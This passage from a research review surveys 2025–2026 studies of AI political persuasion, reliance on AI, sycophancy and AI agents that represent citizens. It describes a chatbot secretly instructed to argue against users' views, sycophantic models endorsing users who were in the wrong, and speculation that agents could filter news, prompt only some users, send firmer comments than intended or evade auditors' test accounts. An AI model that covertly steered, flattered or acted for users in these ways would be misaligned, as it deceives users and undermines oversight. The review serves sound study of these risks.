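Other research suggests that personalisation matters more. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites work in which messages matched to people's personalities or values outperformed generic ones, and an experiment in which GPT-4 beat human debaters when it had demographic information about the person it was debating. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) reports two studies of donation appeals. Personalised appeals raised more than generic ones in only one study, and appeals personalised for the wrong type of person did worse than generic ones in both. An agent that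 has to guess its user's personality risks making that mistake, since models have so far guessed personality poorly from conversation.

None of these experiments gave an AI the kind of information a personal agent might have, such as a year of the user's email or the knowledge that the user's brother has just lost his job. Argyle and colleagues acknowledge that some hard-to-obtain information might work better than the traits they used.

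The nearest evidence comes from outside politics. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people ask a chatbot for relationship advice on five consecutive days. One version remembered the earlier conversations, another had a summary of a long questionnaire about the person, and a third had neither. How close people felt to the chatbot, and how competent and useful they found it, depended more on repeated use than on personalisation. The chatbot wasn't trying to change anyone's opinions, so the study isn't direct evidence about persuasion. But if familiarity makes people easier to persuade, daily use could make an agent more persuasive even without personalisation.

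Personal information could also help with deciding whom to approach, even if it hardly improves what the AI says to them.

### Getting people to act

Political influence often consists of getting people to act on views they already hold. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask UK adults to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects from nuclear disarmament to animal welfare. To sign, people had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address. Conversations averaging seven minutes increased the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

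The approaches that changed the most opinions didn't produce the most signatures. Supplying information about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of eight ways to get signatures, though it still raised the signing rate by 16.2 points. Letting the model mix all the approaches raised it the most, by 23.7 points. Opinions shifted mostly among people who didn't already support the petition, while most of the extra signatures came from people who did.

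So an agent, or the company behind it, might be able to affect what the council hears without changing the resident's view of the forest. If it knew which users favoured the development, it could encourage only those users to comment. Personal data would be far more useful for this than for tailoring arguments, although the petition experiments didn't test selective prompting.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

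All these experiments ensured that a persuasive conversation took place. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested what happens when such conversations have to arise on their own. The researchers built a chatbot app with features such as web search and voice, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants used the app for four weeks before the experiment began and could bring over their preferences from their usual chatbot.

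The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group kept the ordinary chatbot. A second got a chatbot with secret instructions to argue against the person's view of universal basic income, a policy of regular, unconditional payments to everyone. The instructions limited it to a sentence or two, at most once per conversation, and only where the subject fitted naturally. The third group kept the ordinary chatbot for eight weeks and then had one conversation in which a chatbot argued openly against their view.

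Velez and colleagues chose basic income as their topic to give covert persuasion a good chance of working. Few Americans have firm opinions about it, and it fits into conversations about jobs, money or AI. They also paid people to have at least ten conversations a week.

| Shift towards the chatbot's side | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| In standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
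| On a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| On a yes-or-no measure | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread around the average, and here it was about 1.4 points on the five-point scale. If opinions followed a bell curve, a shift of 0.36 standard deviations would move someone from the middle of the group past another 14% of its members, and a shift of 0.034 would move them past about 1%. The covert effect was barely distinguishable from zero on the full scale and was not distinguishable from zero on the yes-or-no measure.

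The figure of 0.034 compares everyone assigned the covert chatbot with everyone who wasn't, even though the chatbot never mentioned basic income to 40% of the people who had it. This is the right figure for judging what a company could achieve by secretly changing a chatbot's instructions, but it understates the effect on people who encountered the arguments.

Velez and colleagues estimated that effect by counting people as exposed only if they had at least one conversation in which the chatbot argued its assigned side, a stricter test than a mere mention. Assignment increased the share of people who met this test by 51 percentage points. If the whole effect came through those conversations, the effect per exposed person is 0.034 divided by 0.51, which the researchers calculated as 0.068 using unrounded figures. That is still less than a fifth of 0.36.

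Basic income rarely came up. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had encountered it, so the researchers added an economic news story and suggested topics to everyone's app. Even then, the chatbot raised it in just 3.4% of the group's conversations. Rarity can't be the whole explanation, though, because people whose earlier conversations offered the most openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, and their opinions moved no further. The covert arguments were also short, with a median of 54 words naming basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open group.

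Timing probably exaggerates the gap. People in the third group gave their opinions straight after the open conversation, while many in the covert group had last seen the arguments days or weeks earlier. In the study of 19 models, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. If the effect of the open conversation had faded at that rate, it would have fallen to about 0.13 to 0.15 standard deviations, roughly four times the covert effect instead of ten. Velez and colleagues had planned to survey people again after four weeks but cancelled because the first effects were so small, so nobody knows how long either effect lasted.

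The researchers looked at people who'd had an opening for the subject to come up within a day of the final survey. Among them, the estimated effect per exposed person was 0.14, about two-fifths of the effect of the open conversation. This group wasn't random, but the result also suggests that timing explains some but not all of the gap.

A smaller test in the same project may be more relevant to agents. During the first four weeks, the researchers paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot, which gave some of them a balanced account and others a more favorable one. The favorable account shifted opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.101 remained three weeks later. A hidden slant can therefore have a moderate and fairly lasting effect when people set out to discuss the subject.

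People seldom set out to discuss politics when they use AI in ordinary life. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for a week in late September 2026, when 0.51% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting and about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. A wider category covering politics, public policy and social issues accounted for 5.75% of conversations.

### What happens when people notice

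Persuasion that is too obvious can put users off. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated conversations, including ones about baseball, and people noticed at once. The chatbot in the field experiment was more restrained, but the covert group still rated it as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them than users of the ordinary version rated theirs. The covert group was also slightly less willing to recommend the chatbot or keep using it.

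Velez and colleagues argue that this commercial cost would discourage a company from trying. The deterrent looks weak at this level of persuasion, because each difference was only about 0.12 standard deviations. The covert group also trusted the chatbot as much as other users did and sent it about as many messages. The commercial cost would probably be higher for a company whose chatbot argued more often or more forcefully.

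Warning people beforehand makes them harder for an AI to persuade. Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested this with 3,208 Americans in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*. Before talking to an AI that would argue against their view, some participants read a few sentences saying that people can prompt AI models to persuade, and that the models may present information selectively. The warning cut the change in opinion by about half. Also telling people which side the AI would argue made no detectable difference, and the warning didn't significantly reduce people's trust in AI generally.

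The warning worked better than sponsorship labels did in the experiments with books, where the reduction was small and could have been chance. People may be more wary about politics than about novels, or they may find a plain statement about motives easier to apply than a label. Orchinik and Rand didn't test whether the warning would also make people resist an AI that was telling them something true and useful. A company that was secretly steering its users would be unlikely to warn them, although a school or a public body could.

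People also dislike the idea of political campaigns using AI to talk to them. For *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the United Kingdom to imagine being contacted by a campaign that disagreed with them on an issue they cared about. The campaign used either a person or a chatbot, and aimed either to inform them or to change their mind. On seven-point scales, people in both countries rated contact by a chatbot almost 0.6 points less acceptable than contact by a person. They also rated the organisation behind it about half a point lower, and were keener to avoid the campaign in future. An open intention to persuade had similar effects, but it increased people's sense of a threat to their freedom to hold their own opinion much more than the use of AI did.

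Yet people were just as willing to talk with the chatbot as with a person. They were also judging a description of the conversation, and having it may be more pleasant than the description suggests. In the fundraising experiment, people who didn't know what they were talking to found the AI more empathetic and enjoyable than the canvassers. The penalty may therefore damage a campaign's reputation more than it discourages people from talking to the chatbot. It may not apply to a personal agent, because someone who asks her own agent about the forest plan won't think of its answer as political outreach.

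### What an agent could do that the chatbot didn't

The field experiment is good evidence that a company would gain little by telling a chatbot to drop occasional remarks about one policy into conversations about other topics. An agent could influence its user's politics in ways the experiment didn't test, but not all of them are likely to have a larger effect.

The choice of sources matters most. The covert chatbot added a sentence or two to otherwise normal answers, so its users still saw the other relevant information. If the resident's agent reads the planning file for her, she may learn only what it selects about the plan. Velez and colleagues acknowledge that drawing on biased sources could have a larger effect than the one they measured. The resident has also raised the subject herself, so the social-media test is a better guide to her case than the main result.

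An agent that prepares a daily news briefing would have an opportunity to influence its user every morning, instead of in 3.4% of conversations. The app in the field experiment also had a daily digest, but the researchers showed every group the same added story, so they didn't test the effect of filtering the news. Users might also be less likely to notice a missing story than an added argument. But most people also get news from friends, television and social media, which would fill some of the gaps.

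Agents can also start conversations. The covert chatbot had to wait for someone to mention jobs or money, which limited its chances to persuade. An agent that sends reminders and updates could bring up a subject whenever it was in the news. These extra chances might have little effect, since more exposure made no visible difference in the field experiment and the weekly surveys didn't clearly show the effect growing. Frequent unprompted remarks about basic income would also be easy to notice.

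A company might prefer to have its agent lean slightly in one political direction on dozens of subjects. The effect on any single opinion could be as small as in the experiment, but together the effects might change which party a person feels closest to. A study of one policy can't show whether small shifts would add up or get lost among other influences. Velez and colleagues point out that a broad slant would be easier for auditors to find, because it would show up in the answers to many different questions. That depends on auditors being able to ask the agent the same questions as its users do. Detection would be harder with agents that tailor their answers to private email and months of memory, because an auditor's test account would have neither.

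Finally, an agent can act on the resident's behalf. The petition experiments show that changing what people do is partly separate from changing what they think, but participants still had to type in their own names. An agent with access to the resident's accounts could fill in the form for her, so that she only has to press a button. It could also remind her of one consultation and not another, or send a comment slightly firmer than she intended. Surveys of her opinions before and after would show no change.

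## Do people who rely on AI stop judging for themselves?

People often accept an AI's answers without checking them, and even ten minutes of AI help can leave them less able or less willing to do the next task alone. But nobody has shown that years of use weaken a person's judgement, because the experiments have lasted only minutes to weeks.

Critics use "dependence" to mean at least four things: accepting answers unchecked, losing a skill or the persistence to use it, turning to a chatbot for approval or comfort, and letting it settle questions about what is right and what matters. In the strict sense, dependence is reliance that a person can't easily give up or that weakens their ability or readiness to judge unaided. Copying an answer isn't dependence in this sense, because the person may still be able to work it out. So evidence that people accept AI answers unchecked doesn't show that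 they have lost the ability to check them.

### Accepting answers unchecked

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 1,372 people seven reasoning problems, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known problem of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people first think it costs 10. Participants with access to a chatbot could consult it whenever they liked. The researchers used hidden instructions to make it give the right answer on some problems and, on others, the tempting wrong answer with a confident explanation.

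In the first experiment, people who could use the chatbot consulted it on just over half the problems. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. They were also more confident in their answers than people working alone (77% compared with 65%), although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

| Share of problems solved | Without AI | AI gives the right answer | AI gives the wrong answer |
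|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third experiment, no bonus or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, bonus and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

The 80% figure exaggerates how often the chatbot misled people, because many of them would have given the tempting wrong answer anyway. Wrong advice cut accuracy by 14 points across all problems, including those on which people ignored the chatbot. If the advice affected only the 53% of cases in which people chose to consult the chatbot, it kept them from answering correctly in about 27% of those cases, which is still a lot.

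In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and were told immediately whether each answer was right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% among people who got neither the bonus nor the feedback. Shaw and Nave always gave the bonus and the feedback together, so it's unclear which of them helped. Even with both, participants followed more than half of the wrong answers.

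In the first experiment, people with more trust in AI were more likely to follow its wrong answers, while people who scored higher on a short intelligence test were more likely to reject them.

### When deferring makes sense

Shaw and Nave call the uncritical adoption of an AI's answer "cognitive surrender". They distinguish it from using a tool such as a calculator to support one's own reasoning, but they don't consider it inherently irrational, and their first experiment supports that view. People who had a chatbot that was wrong half the time solved about 51% of the problems on average, compared with 45.8% for people without it.

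The same figures show how good an adviser has to be. If the chatbot is right with probability p, and people treat it as they did in the experiment, the share of problems they solve is

71.0p + 31.5(1 − p)

This is more than 45.8 whenever p is above about 0.36. A current model would get nearly all such puzzles right, so a person who only wants the answer has good reason to ask one and move on.

The result changes when people have a reason to think hard. On average, the chatbot, which was wrong half the time, did not help participants with the bonus and feedback. They solved 63.3% of the problems on which they could use it and 64.2% of those they had to do alone.

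Deferring to an AI makes sense when its judgment is more reliable than the person's own would be, but it is hard to know when that is true. If an agent books cheap trains, its user can check its record against the timetable. She can't check its choice of flats this way, because she never sees the ones it rejected. She also can't infer much from a good record with trains about how the agent will choose when a landlord is paying its maker.

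Relying on an AI for facts also differs from relying on it for preferences. An agent may well know more than the tenant about rents and bus routes, but not about how much she cares about quiet. Someone who defers to it on both at once may not notice doing so. Shaw and Nave similarly worry that people may not know when or why they have deferred.

### Losing skill, or the will to persist

Deferring to an AI could be reasonable every time and still leave a person worse off when she has to manage without it. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested this in three randomised experiments with 1,222 people. Some participants practised fractions or reading questions with GPT-5 in a sidebar. In the fractions experiments, GPT-5 already had the solutions, so participants could get an answer just by typing "answer?". The researchers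 then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems to do alone.

| | People analysed | Solved after AI help | Solved by people who never had AI | Skipped after AI help | Skipped by people who never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

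The second experiment gives the better estimate for fractions. In the first, the researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but someone bad at fractions could pass by asking the AI. For the second, they tested people beforehand, and the gap in problems solved shrank from 17 points to 6. The difference in skipping also became too small to distinguish from chance.

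It isn't clear that anyone lost a skill. People without AI had just practised on about a dozen fraction problems and seen the solution whenever they made a mistake, while many people with AI had hardly practised at all. The gap may therefore reflect what the AI group failed to learn. This seems less likely for the reading questions, because five practice questions probably don't teach an adult much about reading. A loss of effort seems more likely there, and people who'd had AI did skip more questions. But pay in the fractions experiments didn't depend on getting answers right, so participants lost no money by skipping, and they may have been annoyed at losing the AI's help.

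How people used the AI seems to matter. In the second experiment, 61% of those who had it said they mainly asked for answers, and this group later solved 65% of the final problems. Those who asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, about the same as the 77% for people who never had AI. However, participants chose how to use it. Those who had the AI but said they hadn't used it solved 89%, well above the group that never had it, which suggests that more capable or motivated people were less likely to ask for help.

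Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons why people might give up sooner. Once an AI has solved a few problems in seconds, solving one without it may feel slower and harder than it used to. People who never struggle with a problem also don't find out what they are capable of. Both explanations predict that the effect grows with use, but the sessions lasted only 10 to 15 minutes and the final problems came immediately afterwards, so the experiments can't show whether the effect grows or disappears by the next morning.

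Some evidence comes from longer use. Liu and colleagues cite a trial by Bastani and colleagues in which secondary-school students practised maths with GPT-4 and then did worse without it. A version designed to guide students towards the answer reduced the harm. Liu and colleagues also cite a study of doctors who perform colonoscopies, which suggested that regular use of AI could make them worse at finding problems unaided. That study was observational, so it can't rule out other reasons for the change.

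Sharma and colleagues hold that losing a skill disempowers someone only if she needs it to see the world accurately, to judge what matters to her or to act on that judgment. By that test, few people should mind forgetting how to claim a refund. A tenant who can no longer understand a contract is worse off because she can't tell whether her AI agent has read it properly.

People need persistence for almost any difficult judgement, including whether to believe a confident answer. If AI use permanently weakened it across tasks, people would lose some autonomy even if every answer they got was right. Liu and colleagues have shown only a brief effect on two kinds of schoolwork, and they warn against generalising it to all tasks.

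### Wanting to hear that one is right

People also ask AI systems about quarrels, where an adviser who agrees too readily can do harm. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) began by measuring how common such sycophancy is in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science* in March. On average, 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, using only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

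One person asked whether it had been all right to hang rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human reply, according to The Decoder, was that visitors should take their rubbish home, but GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and blamed the park for not providing bins.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of the experiments, participants imagined being in the wrong in a dispute and read a reply that either took their side or didn't. In the third, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot over eight turns.

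| | Increase in feeling in the right | Decrease in willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or machine-like reply | 62% | 28% |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | 43% | 21% |
| Real quarrel, live conversation | 25% | 10% |

Repairing the relationship meant things like apologising or changing one's behaviour. For real quarrels, the 10% decrease was about half a point on a seven-point scale. Participants also wrote to the other person, and 50% of those who had received a sycophantic response apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who hadn't.

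People were no less susceptible to sycophantic replies when the tone was colder or a label said the reply came from an AI. They trusted a reply less when they thought an AI had written it, but it influenced them just as much. Sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view, which may partly explain their influence.

These experiments compared an AI that told people they were right with one that told them they were wrong, so they can't show how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from criticism. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral version because they found that people often took neutral replies as agreement. A later study of 1,099 people, by some of the same researchers, compared sycophantic and neutral AI. After one conversation, the sycophantic version didn't make people blame the other person more or consider that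 person's perspective less. Blame and perspective-taking aren't the same as willingness to apologise, but the result suggests that flattery alone may do less harm than the headline figures imply.

People rated replies from the AI that agreed with them 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted it more and were 13% more willing to use it again. Some called it "objective" or "honest" when it was only repeating their own view. Cheng and colleagues count this as dependence, but saying one would use a chatbot again is weak evidence of that, since people also return to things they enjoy without depending on them.

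Cheng and colleagues' argument about incentives is stronger. Because users prefer flattery, their ratings can make a model more sycophantic, and a company that makes its model less so may lose customers. The researchers conclude that the market alone is unlikely to solve the problem. But companies sometimes respond to criticism, as OpenAI did when it withdrew an overly sycophantic ChatGPT update in 2025.

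### Comfort over weeks and months

The study with the neutral comparison is part of a larger project that Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) report in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. The project's main experiment followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Some discussed personal matters every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, and others had no AI.

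By the end, people with the sycophantic AI were nearly as inclined to ask it for advice as to ask their close friends and family. On a seven-point scale, the gap between the two was 0.37 points smaller than in the neutral group. The sycophantic group was also slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions (5.51 compared with 5.70). This is probably because they felt almost as well understood by the AI as by the people in their lives, which may have made those people seem less special. But they didn't spend less time with others.

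These effects are small, and not all of them grew. People became more inclined to seek the AI's advice early on, but this inclination stayed about the same for the rest of the three weeks, so it doesn't look like a deepening habit. Their feeling that the AI understood them kept growing, even though it had no memory of earlier conversations. An agent with months of memory might well produce a stronger effect.

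Ibrahim and colleagues also let 500 people try all three kinds of AI without labels. Of these, 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, mostly because they felt it understood them best or found it easiest to talk to. Those who chose the challenging one were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

Other trials of emotional reliance have lasted about a month. In a four-week experiment by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, summarised in *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026), emotional dependence varied with the type of conversation and with whether people typed or spoke to the chatbot. People who initially trusted the chatbot more or found it more appealing became more dependent on it. For *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues varied how strongly an AI tried to form a relationship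 with its users, and had people talk to it in 20 daily sessions. According to Sharma and colleagues, that trial found no clear long-term benefit to people's well-being, even though comfort is the main argument for such systems.

The only evidence over longer periods comes from surveys. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 active users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, and 439 of them again about a year later. Those who used it more for companionship had lower well-being, apparently because they spent less time with people. The study corrected for the large number who dropped out, but it can't rule out that people turned to chatbots because they were becoming lonelier. About a quarter of those who took the second survey (108 people) had stopped using chatbots altogether, so at least some users can break the habit.

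### Handing over value judgements

Experiments provide less evidence about people who let an AI decide what is right or how to live, since researchers can hardly assign someone to do that. Sharma and colleagues instead looked for such cases in 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. One model filtered out conversations with no obvious relevance, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims. A stronger model then graded the rest for three kinds of potential harm, rating each as none, mild, moderate or severe.

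| Potential harm | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | Claude supports questionable beliefs or gives biased information | Claude confirms delusions or invents information |
| Distorted value judgements | The user regularly asks Claude to decide what is right or wrong | The user systematically hands moral judgement to Claude |
| Distorted actions | The user regularly delegates significant decisions | The user delegates many decisions in different areas of life |

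The grades measure potential because researchers can seldom tell from a conversation what a person really values or what they did afterwards. When the researchers compared the model's grades with people's, over 95% were within one level of each other, but moderate and severe are only one level apart. The filter also removed about a tenth of the conversations it should have kept, so the true rates may be slightly higher than reported.

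Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential to distort beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Each of the other two kinds appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. At that 0.076% rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. The number of users at risk could be smaller, because the researchers counted conversations rather than people, and a few heavy users could account for many of those conversations.

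The low average partly reflects how much people use Claude for programming. Software development made up about 40% of conversations, and fewer than 1% of those had moderate or severe potential for harm. The rate was about 8% for relationships and lifestyle, and about 5% each for health and for society and culture. A personal agent that handles its user's messages and appointments would deal with those subjects much more often than a coding assistant does.

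In the worst conversations about relationships, users asked whether they were in the wrong or whether a partner was manipulating them. Claude labelled partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users to leave, having heard only one side. Users rarely objected. Others depended on Claude for the smallest decisions, such as whether to shower or eat first. About a quarter of the studied conversations with moderate or severe reliance involved people who had no human support or had rejected it.

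In about 50 conversations, users sent partners, former partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted or coached them through, and many regretted it at once. Some said "It wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their own intuition. Signs that a user had acted against their values in this way appeared in 0.018% of conversations, and signs that a user had adopted a false belief appeared in 0.048%. The researchers found no sign that anyone had adopted values that weren't their own. But they could detect this only if a user said so in the same conversation, and someone whose values have shifted may never notice.

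People can ask for a verdict without giving up their own judgement. They have always asked friends, priests and therapists whether they are in the wrong, and someone whose partner hits her may need to hear the word "abusive". Sharma and colleagues count a firm moral verdict as potential harm even if it is right, so their figures are best read as counts of conversations in which a bad verdict could do damage. Some evidence also suggests that people weigh what they hear. Akbulut and colleagues cite an experiment in which people followed an AI's moral advice less often when it came with poor reasons.

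Ratings are a poor guide to which conversations did harm. In a separate set of rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for harm got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. So did those in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, perhaps because they didn't know the beliefs were false. Ratings were well below average only where users showed signs of having adopted or acted on something that wasn't their own, and many of those users had expressed regret. A company that relied on ratings would learn about the harm users had noticed, but might reward conversations whose harm they had missed.

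Sharma and colleagues tested whether one of the models that score answers during Claude's training encouraged harmful deference. In 360 invented conversations, choosing the answers this model scored highest didn't make harmful deference much more or much less common.

Potential for harm became more common in the same set of more than 500,000 rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. The cause is unknown. Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 shortly before the sharp rise, but the overall increase took months, and new models alone should have caused a more sudden change. People also talked to Claude more about sensitive subjects, but this doesn't fully explain the increase, because potential for harm rose within those subjects too. Users may have become more willing to discuss their troubles. The mix of people who leave ratings may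 also have changed, for example because better models made fewer ordinary mistakes for users to complain about. The figures cover only rated conversations, so they don't establish that Claude's users in general were becoming more dependent.

### When the AI acts as well as answers

Almost all of this evidence comes from chatbots, whose users must read an answer and decide what to do with it. Agents remove some of those steps. Participants in Shaw and Nave's experiment rejected more wrong answers when they had a bonus and immediate feedback. But people who delegate an errand often get no feedback, as when the tenant never hears about a better flat.

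An agent that does a whole task gives its user even less practice than a chatbot that supplies the answer. For most errands this is a benefit, and it leaves more time for decisions people care about. Losing practice does the most harm when it weakens the skills people need to supervise the agent, such as comparing contracts. A user who hasn't compared two contracts in years will find it harder to judge the agent's choice, and being asked to approve each step won't help much if she can't recognise a bad one. A citizen who no longer reads planning documents could have the same difficulty judging them.

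Sycophancy could also do more damage in an agent than in a chatbot. Suppose the tenant is angry with her flatmate about an unpaid bill. A sycophantic chatbot might tell her that she is right and draft a harsh message, but she would still have to send it, and she might change her mind first. An agent with standing permission to answer her messages could send it before she calms down. But an agent with access to the whole exchange may also find that the flatmate paid last week, while a chatbot has only what she tells it. Which happens more often is an open question, because the experiments on sycophancy used chatbots that were given one side of a quarrel and couldn't act.

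Agents could also be hard to give up for reasons other than lost skill or affection. After a year, an agent might store the tenant's passwords, a list of the landlords she has contacted and her preferences for how her week is arranged. She could be able to do everything herself and still find it too much trouble to leave, even if she had stopped trusting the agent. That would be dependence in the strict sense, and none of these experiments measured it. Participants in Liu and colleagues' trials lost a helper they'd had for ten minutes, which held none of their personal information.

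## Can an agent speak faithfully for a citizen?

Software can already take part in a political discussion on someone's behalf, but there is little evidence that its statements match what that person would have said. In tests, agents have predicted people's political choices better than chance, though sometimes only slightly. On a public platform where agents deliberate for their users, opinions that agents wrote without an interview on the topic were more alike than those they wrote after one, and few users corrected them.

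Suppose the council follows its consultation with an online discussion to produce one public statement about the forest. An AI mediator would help participating residents understand each other and find common ground, while an AI representative would take part on behalf of an absent resident.

The best-known mediator is the Habermas Machine, built by researchers at Google DeepMind. Each member of a small group writes an opinion, the system drafts a statement for the whole group, the members criticise the draft, and the system revises it. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) notes that people preferred its statements to those of human mediators. But everyone still has to read, write and come back, so a mediator does little for people who have no time. A representative removes that limit, but it may misrepresent its user when she isn't there to object.

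### What would count as faithful?

Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, propose judging representatives by the outcome. An agent represents the resident faithfully if the group reaches a result equivalent to the one her own participation would have produced. The wording may differ, as long as the participants would value both results equally. In simplified notation, the agent's failure to represent people is

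gap = max over τ and Q of L(E[Q(ω)], E[Q(ω′)])

Here τ is a procedure for reaching a decision, ω is the outcome when people take part themselves, and ω′ is the outcome when agents replace some or all of them. Q scores how much each participant likes an outcome, E averages over repeated runs, and L measures the difference between the two sets of scores. Because the formula takes the maximum, an agent has to do well even under the procedure and scoring that suit it least.

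Jarrett and colleagues wanted a test that covers the whole discussion, because small errors in imitating the resident can build up over several rounds. They also considered requiring an exact copy of her behaviour, but an agent that makes her point without her typing errors serves her just as well.

They tested the idea on records of 1,662 sessions in which 2,290 people in the UK had used such a mediator. They trained models to write a participant's criticism of the draft from the opinion the participant had already written. When the larger trained model wrote the criticism in place of one person or even the whole group, the estimated value of the final statement to the participants hardly fell. That is encouraging, but another model estimated the value, and the agents worked from opinions people had written themselves.

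One participant accepted a wealth tax but warned that a severe one would drive rich people abroad. The larger trained model kept the warning, while a smaller one simply agreed with the draft and praised its nuance.

The experiment also showed a weakness in judging agents by outcomes. When only one person's criticism was replaced, the choice of model to write the replacement made little difference, probably because the mediator tended to disregard outlying criticisms. In a discussion among thousands, almost any agent would pass, since no single contribution is likely to change the result. Taking the maximum over procedures solves this only if at least one of those procedures lets the resident's contribution affect the result.

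### Changing one's mind, and other things the test leaves out

Suppose the resident opposes the plan, but a real discussion would have persuaded her to accept a smaller development. To pass the test, her agent would have to predict this and accept the compromise for her. She would then have agreed to something she still opposes, because she never heard the arguments that would have persuaded her. An agent that stuck to her present view would fail the test, though she would probably think it had represented her better.

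It is also unclear which version of her the agent should imitate. She might give one answer after five minutes and another after a weekend with the planning file. Fulay, Demir and colleagues (2025), in *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives*, suggest that agents could eventually predict how people would vote if they had much more time and knowledge. Such predictions might lead to better decisions, but they are hard to check because no better-informed version of the resident exists to confirm them, and the actual resident may disagree. The paper proposes showing people the predictions to consider for themselves, which would at least let her reject them.

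An accurate prediction also doesn't give the agent permission to act. A neighbour who knows exactly how the resident would vote still can't cast her vote. Low and Duys accept in *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives* that knowing what someone would prefer falls well short of having a mandate.

### Predicting what someone would choose

Early research tested only whether models could predict preferences. *Large language models (LLMs) as agents for augmented democracy* (Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo, 2024) used 8,719 choices that 267 Brazilians had made between pairs of policies from the two main programmes in the 2022 presidential election. Models trained on half the participants' choices then predicted the other half's from details such as age, education and political leaning. The best model was right about 77% of the time and three others about 70%, compared with 50% for guessing. The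 models also tended to do better than simply predicting that people would always choose the policies of the candidate on their side of the political spectrum.

Those models are now obsolete, and they had no information about the past choices of the people they were predicting. They predicted what people like the resident want, and she may be an exception. They were also less accurate for conservatives and centrists than for liberals, and for people without a degree than for graduates.

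Free Systems' *Training AI to Govern for Us* describes a more recent experiment that let people teach their agents directly. Thirty students in a Stanford class voted on ten real shareholder proposals without knowing that the class would later test their agents on them. They then spent a session explaining their views to the agents, which ran on a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5. On average, the agents matched their students' votes 62% of the time.

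Two agents matched their students on all ten votes. An agent with a 62% chance of being right on each vote would do this less than 1% of the time, so these two were probably better than most at predicting their students' votes. One student had asked her agent for ten questions she would find hard, and the other had told his to challenge his answers. Both approaches sound sensible, but two successes are too few to show that they work, and these students may just have had more predictable views.

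Some students also found that they didn't know what they thought. Sometimes the agent suggested a principle they recognised as their own, and at other times they felt it was doing their thinking for them. The resident may have no settled view on how many homes would justify felling an acre of woodland. If so, the agent has no view to predict yet, and its questions will help to form the one it later represents.

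The agents did worse when the class put them in a mock legislature, where they could trade votes for tokens. One voted against all its student's preferences. Another switched sides on the proposal its student cared about most. To bargain for the resident, an agent would need to know which side she is on, how strongly she feels and what she would give up.

### How Habermolt works

Habermolt, which Low and colleagues describe in their May 2026 report, carries a user's views from an interview through to a collective statement. If the resident joined, her agent would first chat with her, asking one question at a time. It would save whatever seemed important to its memory, a plain text document that it would use in every discussion.

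She could then send it to a particular discussion, and it would first interview her about the topic. Or she could set how often it looks for discussions by itself. It would join any discussion where it judged it knew her well enough, without consulting her, and she might not even know the discussion existed.

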